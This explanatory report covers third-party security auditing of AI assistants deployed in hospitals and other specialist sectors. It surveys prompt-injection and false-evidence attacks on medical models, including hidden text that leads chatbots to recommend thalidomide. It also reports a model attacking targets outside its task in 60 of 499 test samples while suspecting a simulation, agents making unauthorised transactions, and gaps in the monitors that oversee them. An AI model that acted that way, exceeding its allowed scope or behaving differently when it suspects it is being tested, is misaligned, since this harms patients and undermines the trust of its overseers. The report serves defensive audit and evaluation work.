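# Third-party security auditing of AI systems deployed in specialist sectors

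## What a deployed AI system is and what it means to audit its security

Third-party security auditing of AI systems is the examination of an AI product, or of claims about it, by a body that neither built the product nor uses it. The auditor works against stated criteria and assumes that someone may deliberately attack the system. This matters for hospitals, banks, utilities and public services because they now buy systems that run on general-purpose language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. For example, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* says that 505,000 clinicians and support staff are to get Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant, which the health service expects them to use to draft patient letters. Microsoft knows how Copilot works, but a medical secretary knows what happens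 to a letter after it leaves the ward. An attacker can exploit gaps between the developer's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of the work.

### The parts of a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to summarise referral letters, in which family doctors, opticians and outside clinics ask a specialist to see a patient. The assistant reads each letter, looks up the patient's record and the hospital's referral rules, and writes a half-page summary with a suggested urgency. A triage nurse accepts or changes the urgency. The assistant then puts the patient on a waiting list and sends the summary to the referring clinic.

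The hospital is fictional, but real hospitals run similar software. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, mostly to find information and to prepare summaries and notes.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
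| Model | Turns the text it receives into a summary | Model developer |
| Instructions (the "system prompt") | Set the task, the format and the limits | Product vendor, sometimes with additions by the hospital |
| Document search | Fetches passages from the patient's record and the referral rules | Vendor builds it; hospital supplies the documents |
| Tools | Update the waiting list and send the copy | Vendor builds the connections; hospital grants the permissions |
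| Filters | Screen text on its way into and out of the model | Vendor, sometimes the model developer |
| Human reviewer | Accepts or corrects the suggested urgency | Hospital |

The model developer and the product vendor both count as developers, since one trains the model and the other builds the product around it. The hospital is the deployer because it puts the system into use. The deployed system consists of its users and everything in the table. The letters come from outside, and none of the three organisations controls them.

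This division of control can change. Yuksel's hospital ran the model, Qwen3-235B, on its own premises, so it took on work that a vendor or cloud company would otherwise do.

The nurse belongs in the table because vendors and hospitals count on her to check the system's output, and the claim that she does so needs testing like any other. In Computer Weekly's *Oracle readies AI note-taker for NHS*, clinicians who tried Oracle's note-taking software say that they review and approve its drafts. But hospitals buy such software to save time. In a small Welsh trial reported in Nation.Cymru's *AI cuts time spent writing clinic letters by 70% in Welsh NHS trial* (2026), an AI tool cut the time staff spent writing clinic letters by 70 per cent. A reviewer who compared every line of a draft with its source would lose some of that saving. Hospitals also cannot assume that users will report what they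 notice, since Yuksel found that feedback fell once the assistant moved from a one-month pilot into routine use.

### Flaws, vulnerabilities and attacks

A flaw is any condition of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not someone attacks the system. For example, the document search might match patients by name and date of birth, and sometimes retrieve the record of another patient who shares both. The nurse may then read about someone else's penicillin allergy.

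A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In this hospital, the search is a vulnerability because a copy of the summary goes back to the referring clinic. Anyone who can pass as a referring clinic can put a stranger's name and birth date on a letter and receive a summary that draws on the stranger's record. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model. The search works as the vendor built it, and the hospital switched on the return copy for good clinical reasons.

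Whether a flaw is exploitable depends on who might try, and a threat model sets this down: who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what harm would follow. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives four aims for attackers of systems that generate text or images:

- to disrupt the service
- to make the system work against its purpose
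- to obtain private information
- to get round restrictions on use

It also sorts attackers' capabilities into control of the training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and control of resources, such as documents, that the model reads while it runs. A threat model for the referral assistant might include a patient who wants an earlier appointment and can alter a letter before it reaches the hospital, but has no other access. If the attempt succeeds, a sicker patient waits longer. This attacker controls a resource and needs no hospital login.

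The most likely method is prompt injection, which means placing text in a system's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker could use white type on a white page, which the nurse would not see, to instruct the assistant to report symptoms that call for urgent care. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) describes a similar case in recruitment, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. Both cases are indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes something that the system will later read but never uses the system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions in as a user.

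David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, so it receives the vendor's instructions, the referral rules and the letter as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and training make a successful injection less likely, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule it out, and he advises designers to limit what a misled model can do. An auditor who accepts this will spend less effort on whether injection is possible and more on what it could reach: the waiting list, the record and the return copy.

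A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A hospital employee might use role-play to get the assistant to recommend drug doses, even though the vendor has configured it not to. The boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection is disputed. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification. The 2025 edition puts both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks". For a hospital, the practical difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection.

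Red teaming is testing a system by acting as an adversary would. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that the term covers different jobs. Cybersecurity red teams attack the whole software stack, while content red teams try to make the application produce bad output. IMDA also counts testing with harmless but confusing inputs as red teaming, which most security specialists would not. If a vendor says it has "red-teamed" the referral assistant, a hospital needs to ask whether someone attacked the assistant's servers or tested it with deceptive letters.

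### Why testing the model does not test the system

Much of the available evidence about AI security concerns models. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) splits an application into an outer shell of ordinary software, a middle layer that assembles the prompt, and the model at the core. It attributes the focus on models to a division of labour in which traditional software testing deals mainly with the shell and AI security research concentrates on the core. In the referral assistant, the middle layer combines the outsider's letter with the vendor's instructions.

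Goh, Khoo and colleagues tried out a testing framework on several applications in their own organisation, and argue in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) that system prompts, document search and filters all change how safe an application is. They can make it safer or less safe. A model that resists nearly every injection can still be dangerous in a product whose tools can alter any patient's place on any list, because a single successful injection does serious damage. A model that falls for most injections may do little harm if the product can only show a nurse a paragraph next to the original letter. A hospital cannot tell from the model's score alone which kind of product it has bought. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, similarly argues that a model ranked highly on public leaderboards may still fail once a developer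 combines it with an organisation's own data, filters and search.

Testing the whole system from outside is necessary but leaves some faults hidden. IMDA distinguishes output testing, which treats the application as a closed box, from component testing, which looks inside. The assistant might suggest the right urgency even though its search fetched the wrong department's rules. It would then pass an output test, and the fault would go unnoticed until a letter arrived for which the two sets of rules differed. To find such faults, testers can examine one part alone, or remove a part and repeat the test. If hidden instructions succeed just as often with the input filter switched off, the filter was giving no protection against them.

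Sample size is a further limit. IMDA's guidance says that roughly 10,000 prompts are needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. That looks too low. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them have only about a 63 per cent chance of producing even one such failure, and 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000. Even a large random sample is a poor guide to security, because an attacker looks for the rare input that works and then reuses it.

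The test set-up should also match the hospital's. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reach the system as its users do, to reproduce its tools, filters and memory, and to isolate the test from live services. For the referral assistant, this means a working copy with invented patients and a waiting list that nobody uses to book appointments. The test letters should look like real ones, including bad scans and three-page histories that leave the question to the last line. A sector specialist, meaning someone with working knowledge of the field such as the triage nurse, can describe what real letters look like, which an engineer at the vendor probably can't do.

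### Evaluation, verification and audit

People often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models, defines them separately. Evaluation measures or characterises how a system or organisation behaves. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the subject meets the applicable standards.

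In the hospital, an evaluator might send 400 letters with hidden instructions through the test copy and find that the urgency changes in 12 of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, is then 3 per cent. To check the vendor's claim that the assistant cannot change the waiting list before a nurse approves, a verifier might read the permissions and try to make the assistant do so. An auditor draws on both kinds of work and judges the results against criteria, which are needed to decide whether 3 per cent is a pass or a failure.

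Singapore AISI suggests two ways of setting them. Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and the developer must fix them and test again. Releasing another patient's record is surely one of these. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with an earlier version or with human performance, such as how often nurses misjudge urgency when they read the letters themselves.

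Checks also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party check, an organisation examines its own product. Computer Weekly reports that NHS England runs a register of AI note-taking suppliers, 19 at the time, who must comply with standards on clinical safety, technology and data protection, and who certify their own compliance. In a second-party check, the customer examines the supplier, as when the hospital tests the assistant before it signs a contract. In a third-party check, a body independent of both carries out the examination.

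The vendor has the best access to the system but an interest in a good result. The hospital has reason to be strict, but it sees only what the vendor agrees to show, and if it builds its own assistant, as Yuksel's hospital did, its tests are first-party. An outside auditor starts out independent but has to get access from the vendor and learn from the hospital how referrals work.

Penetration testing is a form of evaluation in which specialists try to break into a system within agreed limits. Any of the three parties can carry it out. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities within a stated scope. It brings in third parties but produces individual findings rather than an assessment of the whole system. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard. It may come from an independent auditor or, as with Oracle's note-taker,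 from the supplier itself.

How much an audit of the model developer helps the hospital is debatable. Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because improvements there reach every downstream product. They argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, which seems too strong for security. NIST describes systems whose designers assume that the model will produce malicious output when attacked. An auditor who makes the same assumption can judge the referral assistant's permissions without knowing much about the model. But an audit of the developer cannot replace an audit of the deployment, and Brundage and colleagues call for sector-specific and deployment-level checks alongside audits of developers. Even a thorough audit of the developer would not find the namesake search or the return copy, because the vendor and the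 hospital add those.

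## Why developers miss vulnerabilities in fields they do not know

The vendor of the referral assistant probably tests its product, but a competent tester could still miss the vulnerability in the namesake search, even though it takes little skill to exploit. To get a vulnerability fixed, a tester has to think of the failure, trigger it, recognise the output as harmful, and rate it as serious enough to fix. Security skill helps most with triggering the failure, while the other steps depend heavily on knowing how the hospital works.

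### What each step requires

A tester who has never worked in a hospital will probably start with attacks that succeeded on other products, such as hidden instructions or a stolen password. A triage nurse knows that two patients can share a name and birth date and that the referring clinic gets a copy of the summary, so the nurse can see how an attacker might exploit a match to have one patient's summary sent to the other's clinic. A benefits caseworker knows which changes of circumstances raise a payment immediately and which require a document first, so the caseworker can guess which changes a dishonest claimant would falsely report.

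Triggering a failure takes the right test data as well as skill with models and software. Suppose the vendor fills its test copy with a few hundred randomly invented patients. Almost certainly, no two will share both a name and a birth date, so the search will find the right record every time. Someone who knows that real patients sometimes share both would add such a pair.

Testers who don't know a field can miss an attack that worked. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an optician's letter telling the assistant to play down the patient's symptoms. The tester checks the suggested urgency, finds it unchanged and records a pass. But in the summary, "sudden loss of vision" has become "loss of vision". A triage nurse would know that the word "sudden" can be the difference between an emergency and a routine appointment.

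The severity of a violation also depends on the sector. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, describes a severity scale used to test "dots", always-on office agents that run on Astra. OpenAI rated actions such as carrying information between unrelated tasks as moderate, on the grounds that a reasonable user might not strongly object. Moderate violations appeared in 8.6 per cent of samples when five other tasks came between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent when ten did. But two unrelated tasks may concern two patients in a hospital, or two of a bank's clients on opposite sides of a takeover. The scale has a higher grade for serious exposure, but a grader has to know the field to recognise that the exposure is serious.

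Tolerance for ordinary errors varies in the same way. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's IMDA, notes that a healthcare application may have to meet a much stricter limit on invented statements than an internal helpdesk.

### A worked example

The chance of discovery is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded:

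P(discovery) = P(think) × P(trigger, given think) × P(recognise, given trigger) × P(rate high, given recognise)

The numbers below are illustrative and come from no study.

| Step | Generalist tester | Tester paired with a sector specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Think of the failure | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Trigger it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognise the output as harmful | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Rate it high enough to be fixed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
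| All four | about 3% | about 30% |

A generalist working with a specialist is about ten times as likely to succeed as the generalist alone, even though the pair has no more attacking skill. If the vendor instead gave the generalist perfect attack tools, so that triggering a vulnerability never failed, the chance of success would rise only to about 5 per cent. It would rise to 10 per cent if a specialist helped plan the tests but never saw the results, and to about 9 per cent if the specialist only reviewed the results. The vendor needs the specialist for both planning and review to get the full benefit.

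Hiring more generalists is a poor substitute. Even if they worked independently, it would take 12 or 13 of them to match the pair, and people with the same training tend to miss the same things. If they all thought of the same failures and recognised the same harms, no number of them could exceed 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). Sector knowledge without attacking skill also does badly. A small vendor founded by nurses might score 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 10 per cent.

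The calculation simplifies real testing. A specialist may also improve the triggering step, as with the namesake records, or the rating step, as with the two patients. Discovery doesn't always follow this order either, because an automated attacker can produce thousands of inputs without anyone having a particular failure in mind. Recognition then matters even more, since scoring software counts only what someone has programmed it to count. OpenAI sent dots 16,600 machine-written attack emails and scored none as successful. That test looked for unauthorised actions such as disclosing private information or diverting a payment, so it would probably not have counted a summary that lost the word "sudden".

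### What the developer does not see

Developers learn from real use. OpenAI, for example, builds some of its tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and checks factual accuracy on conversations in which users flagged an error. But a problem enters these tests only after a person or program has noticed it. A nurse may not notice a missing word, or may notice it and not report it.

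A developer can get realistic test tasks most easily from its own staff. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the final turn of each. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious oversteps by Astra, compared with 73 by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was large, but the work was software engineering at an AI company. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about its internal use more than about its customers' use.

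Privacy promises also limit what the developer can learn. OpenAI has committed not to retain some customers' data, so it can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation. A hospital has good reason to want that commitment, but it means OpenAI learns less about what went wrong with the hospital's letters.

The developer also doesn't know the attackers specific to the field. A bank's fraud team knows which scams its customers fell for last month, and a benefits office knows which false documents are in circulation. Neither is likely to publish the details, so a developer can't learn them from general reading.

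The standard tests mostly measure harms that could arise anywhere. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. On difficult prompts, OpenAI mainly measures how often the model's responses comply with its safety policies, and a summary that makes an emergency sound routine may well comply. OpenAI also tests for unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces, but their tasks, which include messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales, are closer to those of an ordinary office than to those of a hospital ward or a power station's control room. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to get results that apply much beyond the settings evaluators tested.

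### Which fields the system cards cover

OpenAI's card for Astra, published in September 2026, covers specialist fields very unevenly.

| Field | Work described in the Astra card | Outside specialists tested the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Capability and refusal tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk; question sets by working scientists | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Hacking tests by Irregular, a security lab; jailbreak attempts by four private red-team firms | Yes |
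| Health | Benchmark scores; simulated conversations about mental health | None described |
| Finance | Tests for unauthorised transactions in general office software; a threat scenario about an attack on financial systems | None from the sector described |
| Utilities | A threat scenario about the disruption of industrial control systems | None from the sector described |
| Law | No dedicated test described | None described |
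| Benefits offices | No dedicated test described | None described |

Outside specialists tested two of the seven fields. The health benchmarks measure the quality of a model's answers. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. That result may reassure a doctor who asks Astra a question, but it doesn't show how Astra would handle a referral letter that someone had tampered with.

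In its threat scenarios, OpenAI treats finance and utilities as targets and asks whether an attacker could use Astra to break into a bank or disrupt a power plant. A bank that has bought an assistant built on Astra also needs to know whether an attacker could turn that assistant against the bank's customers.

Other recent cards focus on similar topics. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests on chemical and biological weapons, AI research, cyberattacks, user wellbeing, elections and the behaviour of agents. These are kinds of harm or capability, so a hospital or law firm would have to work out for itself which apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two cheaper models, again gives health its own heading, with one general benchmark and two sets of mental health tests. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews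 a newer OpenAI card and groups its threat assessments under biology, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

Developers choose these fields because they fear catastrophe there. Once OpenAI has chosen a field, it can find experts. It had scientists with doctorates write test questions based on laboratory procedures they had used, and it brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to discuss threats. The largest AI developers' lack of sector testing therefore seems to reflect their priorities more than their ability.

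### Few testers and short deadlines

Small vendors have less choice about how much attention each sector gets. One might sell the same document assistant to clinics, insurers, councils and law firms, and employ two security specialists. Divided evenly, that is half a specialist per sector, and less once they have patched servers and answered customers' questionnaires. Without staffing figures for small vendors, we can only guess how common this is.

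A large laboratory can make up for some shortages with computing power. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra took 200,000 hours on high-end AI chips, counting only the time used to run the model under attack. In the worked example, computing power on that scale mainly improves the triggering step, and it adds little if nobody has given the attacking software a definition of a namesake.

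Outside help is scarce as well. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Evaluators get little time even in the fields that developers choose to have tested. SecureBio agreed to five business days with Astra before its release but received four, and narrowed its assessment to fit the time available. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its planned tests of how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent.

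Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A sector test would probably need longer, because the testers first have to build something like the deployer's workflow. A hospital would struggle to free a triage nurse from the rota in that time, let alone write realistic letters and invent patients to go with them.

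Developers sometimes put safety ahead of commercial pressure. OpenAI required Astra-based models to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model stays within its limits, before its own staff could use them. It also paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards. But these controls address the severe dangers that OpenAI tracks. Its description of them doesn't suggest that it would delay a release because the model hadn't been tested in a benefits office.

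### When responsibility falls between two organisations

A hospital may assume that the model developer watches for dangerous behaviour, while the developer assumes that the product vendor has set things up correctly. OpenAI runs a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. The monitor doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of the interfaces programmers use to connect products to OpenAI's models. On the Responses interface, it can raise an alert about some kinds of request but can't pause the conversation. The vendor chooses the interface, so a hospital that has read about the monitor may own a product that runs without it. Business customers can arrange to receive the alerts, but if the vendor holds the account, an alert may never reach the hospital.

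Instructions can go missing in the same way. OpenAI supplies a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user for approval. In deliberately tricky workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0 per cent of the time without the policy and 7.4 per cent with it. Astra depends on the policy less, with rates of 6.8 per cent without it and 4.3 per cent with it. A vendor that writes its own instructions could leave the policy out without realising its effect, and the hospital would have no obvious way to notice.

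Reports of flaws also get lost between organisations. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that developers will miss important flaws without regular reports from users. A flaw in one system often exists in similar ones, yet many researchers never report what they find, and others tell only one developer. Companies do not always tell the public when they build general models into products, so it is also hard to identify everyone who should be told about a flaw. For example, a clinic that discovers a problem with its AI assistant may not know which developer made the underlying model.

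### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that sector specialists would find more vulnerabilities than in-house teams is indirect. A direct test would give an in-house team and an outside sector team the same deployed system, access and number of days, then count the serious vulnerabilities each found. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for outside evaluation on other grounds, such as jailbreaks that work on several providers' systems and poor arrangements for reporting flaws.

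The Astra card allows rough comparisons between OpenAI's own testers and outsiders, with mixed results. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's automated tests. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time if they had 15 attempts at each scenario. At the rate in OpenAI's tests, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore more effective, but the two sets of attacks aren't equivalent because Gray Swan selected its set from earlier attack competitions.

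A different scenario can also reveal a failure that the developer's own test does not. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area, but Astra never attacked it. The UK institute designed its own exercise after models had attacked real open-source projects. In 60 of 499 samples of that exercise, Astra went after simulated targets outside its task. Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, so its behaviour in the real world might differ.

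OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, while the four private firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, but the firms could see only which safeguard had blocked them. Differences in the criteria and in the timing of fixes may explain part of the result, but access clearly matters, and an outside nurse or fraud investigator would normally have less of it than these firms did.

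None of these testers took part as specialists in hospitals, banks or benefits, so the comparisons show only that outsiders can contribute different ideas. Deployers might also be able to do the job themselves. A large bank can have its own fraud investigator and penetration tester work together, and both know the bank's systems better than an outsider would. A small clinic usually can't do the same. Even the bank may have no access to the vendor's document search or the developer's filters, and a hospital's security team may know its network well but never have read a referral letter.

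General defences also protect sectors that the developer has never studied. When OpenAI makes Astra harder to mislead with hidden text, a referral assistant built on Astra should become safer, but the namesake search would not change. Sector specialists probably add most when the vulnerability lies in the deployer's records, permissions and routines, and least when it lies in the model.

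## What vulnerabilities in specialist sectors look like

A successful attack on an AI assistant in a hospital, bank or waterworks often produces work that looks normal but reaches the wrong conclusion. For example, a referral summary may have its usual length and tone but suggest the wrong urgency. Most general security tests check for failures that are easier to spot, such as a leaked password or a forbidden reply.

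An attacker can make an AI assistant reach the wrong conclusion either by hiding a command in the text it reads, which is prompt injection, or by putting false information there. For example, a referral letter could tell the assistant to mark the patient as urgent, or it could falsely claim that the patient has lost 12 kilograms. A filter that searches for commands will let the false claim through. Researchers often call both methods prompt injection, and several of the studies below mix them.

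### Healthcare

People might attack a medical AI assistant for many reasons. A supplement seller might want it to recommend a product, a patient might want an earlier appointment, and a criminal might want to blackmail the hospital. They can reach the assistant through a letter, a web page, a scan from an outside clinic or the patient's own browser, without breaking into the record system.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) measured how easily an attacker could make a chatbot recommend an unsafe treatment. In one of its 12 scenarios, the attacker wanted the chatbot to suggest thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Others involved oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a tension headache, and red ginseng for high blood pressure.

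Each scenario was a six-turn conversation with a simulated patient. At the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, software added hidden text to the patient's message. Some of the text used details of the patient's case to make an unsafe treatment seem suitable, and some cited invented studies or guidelines. The attack succeeded if the chatbot recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn. At the fifth, the patient asked whether the advice was safe.

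The researchers ran every scenario on each of three models, three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 conversations where it was used, or 94.4 per cent. Only 4 of the 108 conversations without the attack contained the unsafe recommendation.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6, after the safety question |
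|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Attacks seeking more dangerous advice succeeded almost as often. The paper reports success in 27 of 27 moderate-harm attacks, 42 of 45 high-harm attacks and 33 of 36 extremely high-harm attacks. The last two figures seem to be swapped, because the paper lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones, which would give 45 and 36 attacks. Both rates are above 90 per cent either way. Claude 3 Haiku showed the clearest resistance, refusing to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

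These models were small and cheap, and they are now old, with training data that ended between August 2023 and June 2024. In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, using hidden text that malicious code in the patient's browser would add to the first message. The attack worked in all five tries on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five tries are too few to estimate the exact rate well, since an attack that works 55 per cent of the time would succeed in all five about once in 20 experiments. Malicious code in a browser could usually also rewrite the answer on the patient's screen, so the experiment is better evidence that the models accept false medical claims than that attackers can do more harm than before.

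Newer models don't always resist attacks better. In *INFUSE* (2026), a general benchmark of indirect injection scored by an AI judge, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of cases and against the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6 per cent. The smaller GPT-5 Nano did better than both, at 8.4 per cent.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also tested models released in 2026. It took 10,932 medical exam-style questions and added a false sentence in support of a wrong answer. In one example, a false threshold changes a model's advice on how to manage a melanoma. Across 11 model configurations, models that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer 51.5 per cent of the time, and average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 per cent.

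False statements misled GPT-5.4 at a rate of 36.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 39.9 per cent, both set to medium reasoning. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to high reasoning, was 65.0 per cent. Yet Gemini had scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the original questions, with 83.5 per cent against 81.3. A hospital choosing between these two models on exam scores would have picked the one that was misled nearly twice as often.

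The effect of the false sentence depended heavily on its apparent source. It changed 18.5 per cent of correct answers when it appeared as the patient's belief, 65.2 per cent when stated as fact, and 69.5 per cent when it was part of a guideline, discharge note or standard procedure. A vendor that tests its assistant with odd claims from patients could therefore miss its vulnerability to false notes in a clinic's usual style, which someone who reads discharge notes every day can write convincingly.

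False evidence changed fewer answers when the prompt also contained true evidence. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a true sentence for the right answer along with false ones for all the wrong answers, only 18.7 per cent of correct answers changed. The referral assistant might benefit in the same way if the patient's record contradicts a false letter, but for a new patient it may have only the letter.

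A panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the models' answers and judged that 34 (38.2 per cent) were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could cause serious harm. This rate probably does not apply to attacked questions in general, because at least 75 of the 89 answers (84 per cent) were wrong, compared with an average of 62 per cent in the whole test.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 that can interpret images, though the idea of attacking medical AI through its ordinary inputs is older. The test images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and included scans, endoscopy pictures, tissue slides and photographs of skin. In some tests, the image itself contained an instruction to report healthy tissue, sometimes in type so small or faint that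 a doctor would probably overlook it.

The models missed between 17 and 41 per cent of the cancers without an attack, and between 57 and 92 per cent with one. The study's attack success rate, roughly the increase in missed cancers, ranged from 33 per cent for Claude 3 Opus to 67 per cent for GPT-4o. The figures are now dated, but hospitals still receive images in the ways the study describes. An outside radiologist may send them on an unprotected disc or through a server, and anyone who can alter them in transit can attack the hospital's model without access to its network.

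A general injection test can miss all of this. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of a healthcare agent, notes that the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used general benchmark, are not clinical and may miss answers that comply with a safety policy but are still dangerous to a patient. The study's own attacks were hidden where a hospital would expect medical text, such as free-text visit notes and the data attached to X-ray records.

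*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public contest in which 8.5 per cent of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. In the thalidomide scenario, all five attempts against the same model succeeded. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the contest allowed many kinds of attack by people of varying skill, while the medical researchers reused one attack they had refined. But a hospital that saw only the contest result would have little idea how vulnerable the model was in the thalidomide scenario.

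### Counting severe harm separately from attack success

A single attack success rate doesn't show how harmful the successful attacks are. Two hospitals could test their AI assistants and both find a rate of 59.4 per cent, even if the successful attacks at one mostly make the assistant repeat a dubious claim, while many at the other lead it to recommend a dangerous dose.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, measure the two things separately. An AI judge grades each answer to an attacked question from 0, for a safe answer, to 4, for a catastrophic one. They then calculate two rates from the same grades:

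- attack success rate = answers graded 2 or higher ÷ all attacked questions
- clinical harm event rate = answers graded 3 or higher ÷ all attacked questions

The first differs slightly from the usual attack success rate because it depends on how harmful the answer is, not directly on whether the attacker got what they wanted. The second can never be higher than the first, but it can be much lower.

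The benchmark has 9,697 cases. In 644 of them the attack is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a document that the system has supposedly retrieved, such as a false update to a guideline. The rest are harmless or borderline questions, which show whether a model refuses too much. These are some of the results for attacks in documents, with no added defence:

| Model | Attack success rate | Clinical harm event rate |
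|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 56.2% | 26.6% |

Qwen and Llama had the same attack success rate, but Llama's answers were severely harmful more than 20 times as often. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, had a lower attack success rate than Mixtral but nearly three times its rate of severe harm.

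The same can happen when a developer tests a defence. A vendor that looked only at attack success would have rejected one defence in the benchmark, which rewrites the user's question and cleans the retrieved documents. With it, MedGemma's attack success rate rose slightly, from 56.2 to 57.8 per cent, but its rate of severe harm fell from 26.6 to 9.4 per cent.

Lee, Jang and Choi suggest that a model misled by a document often copies the document's framing or citation without giving dangerous advice. Attacks in the user's question tend to ask for a specific dose or decision, so they usually cause severe harm when they work. According to the paper's introduction, attacks in documents cause several times more severe harm in high-risk categories, but in the main results every model had a higher overall rate of severe harm when the attack was in the question. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the rate was 65.7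 per cent for attacks in the question and 7.8 per cent for attacks in documents.

The exact figures call for some caution. The percentages for attacks in documents are all consistent with a test of 64 cases, so Qwen's 1.6 per cent would be one answer and Llama's 37.5 per cent would be 24. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may be. The judge was a Qwen model, which might favour its own family. When the researchers compared it with human experts on two sets of 150 answers, it caught 75 per cent of the most severe cases in one set and 91 per cent in the other. The models tested are also from an earlier generation, so the benchmark is now more useful for its method than for its ranking.

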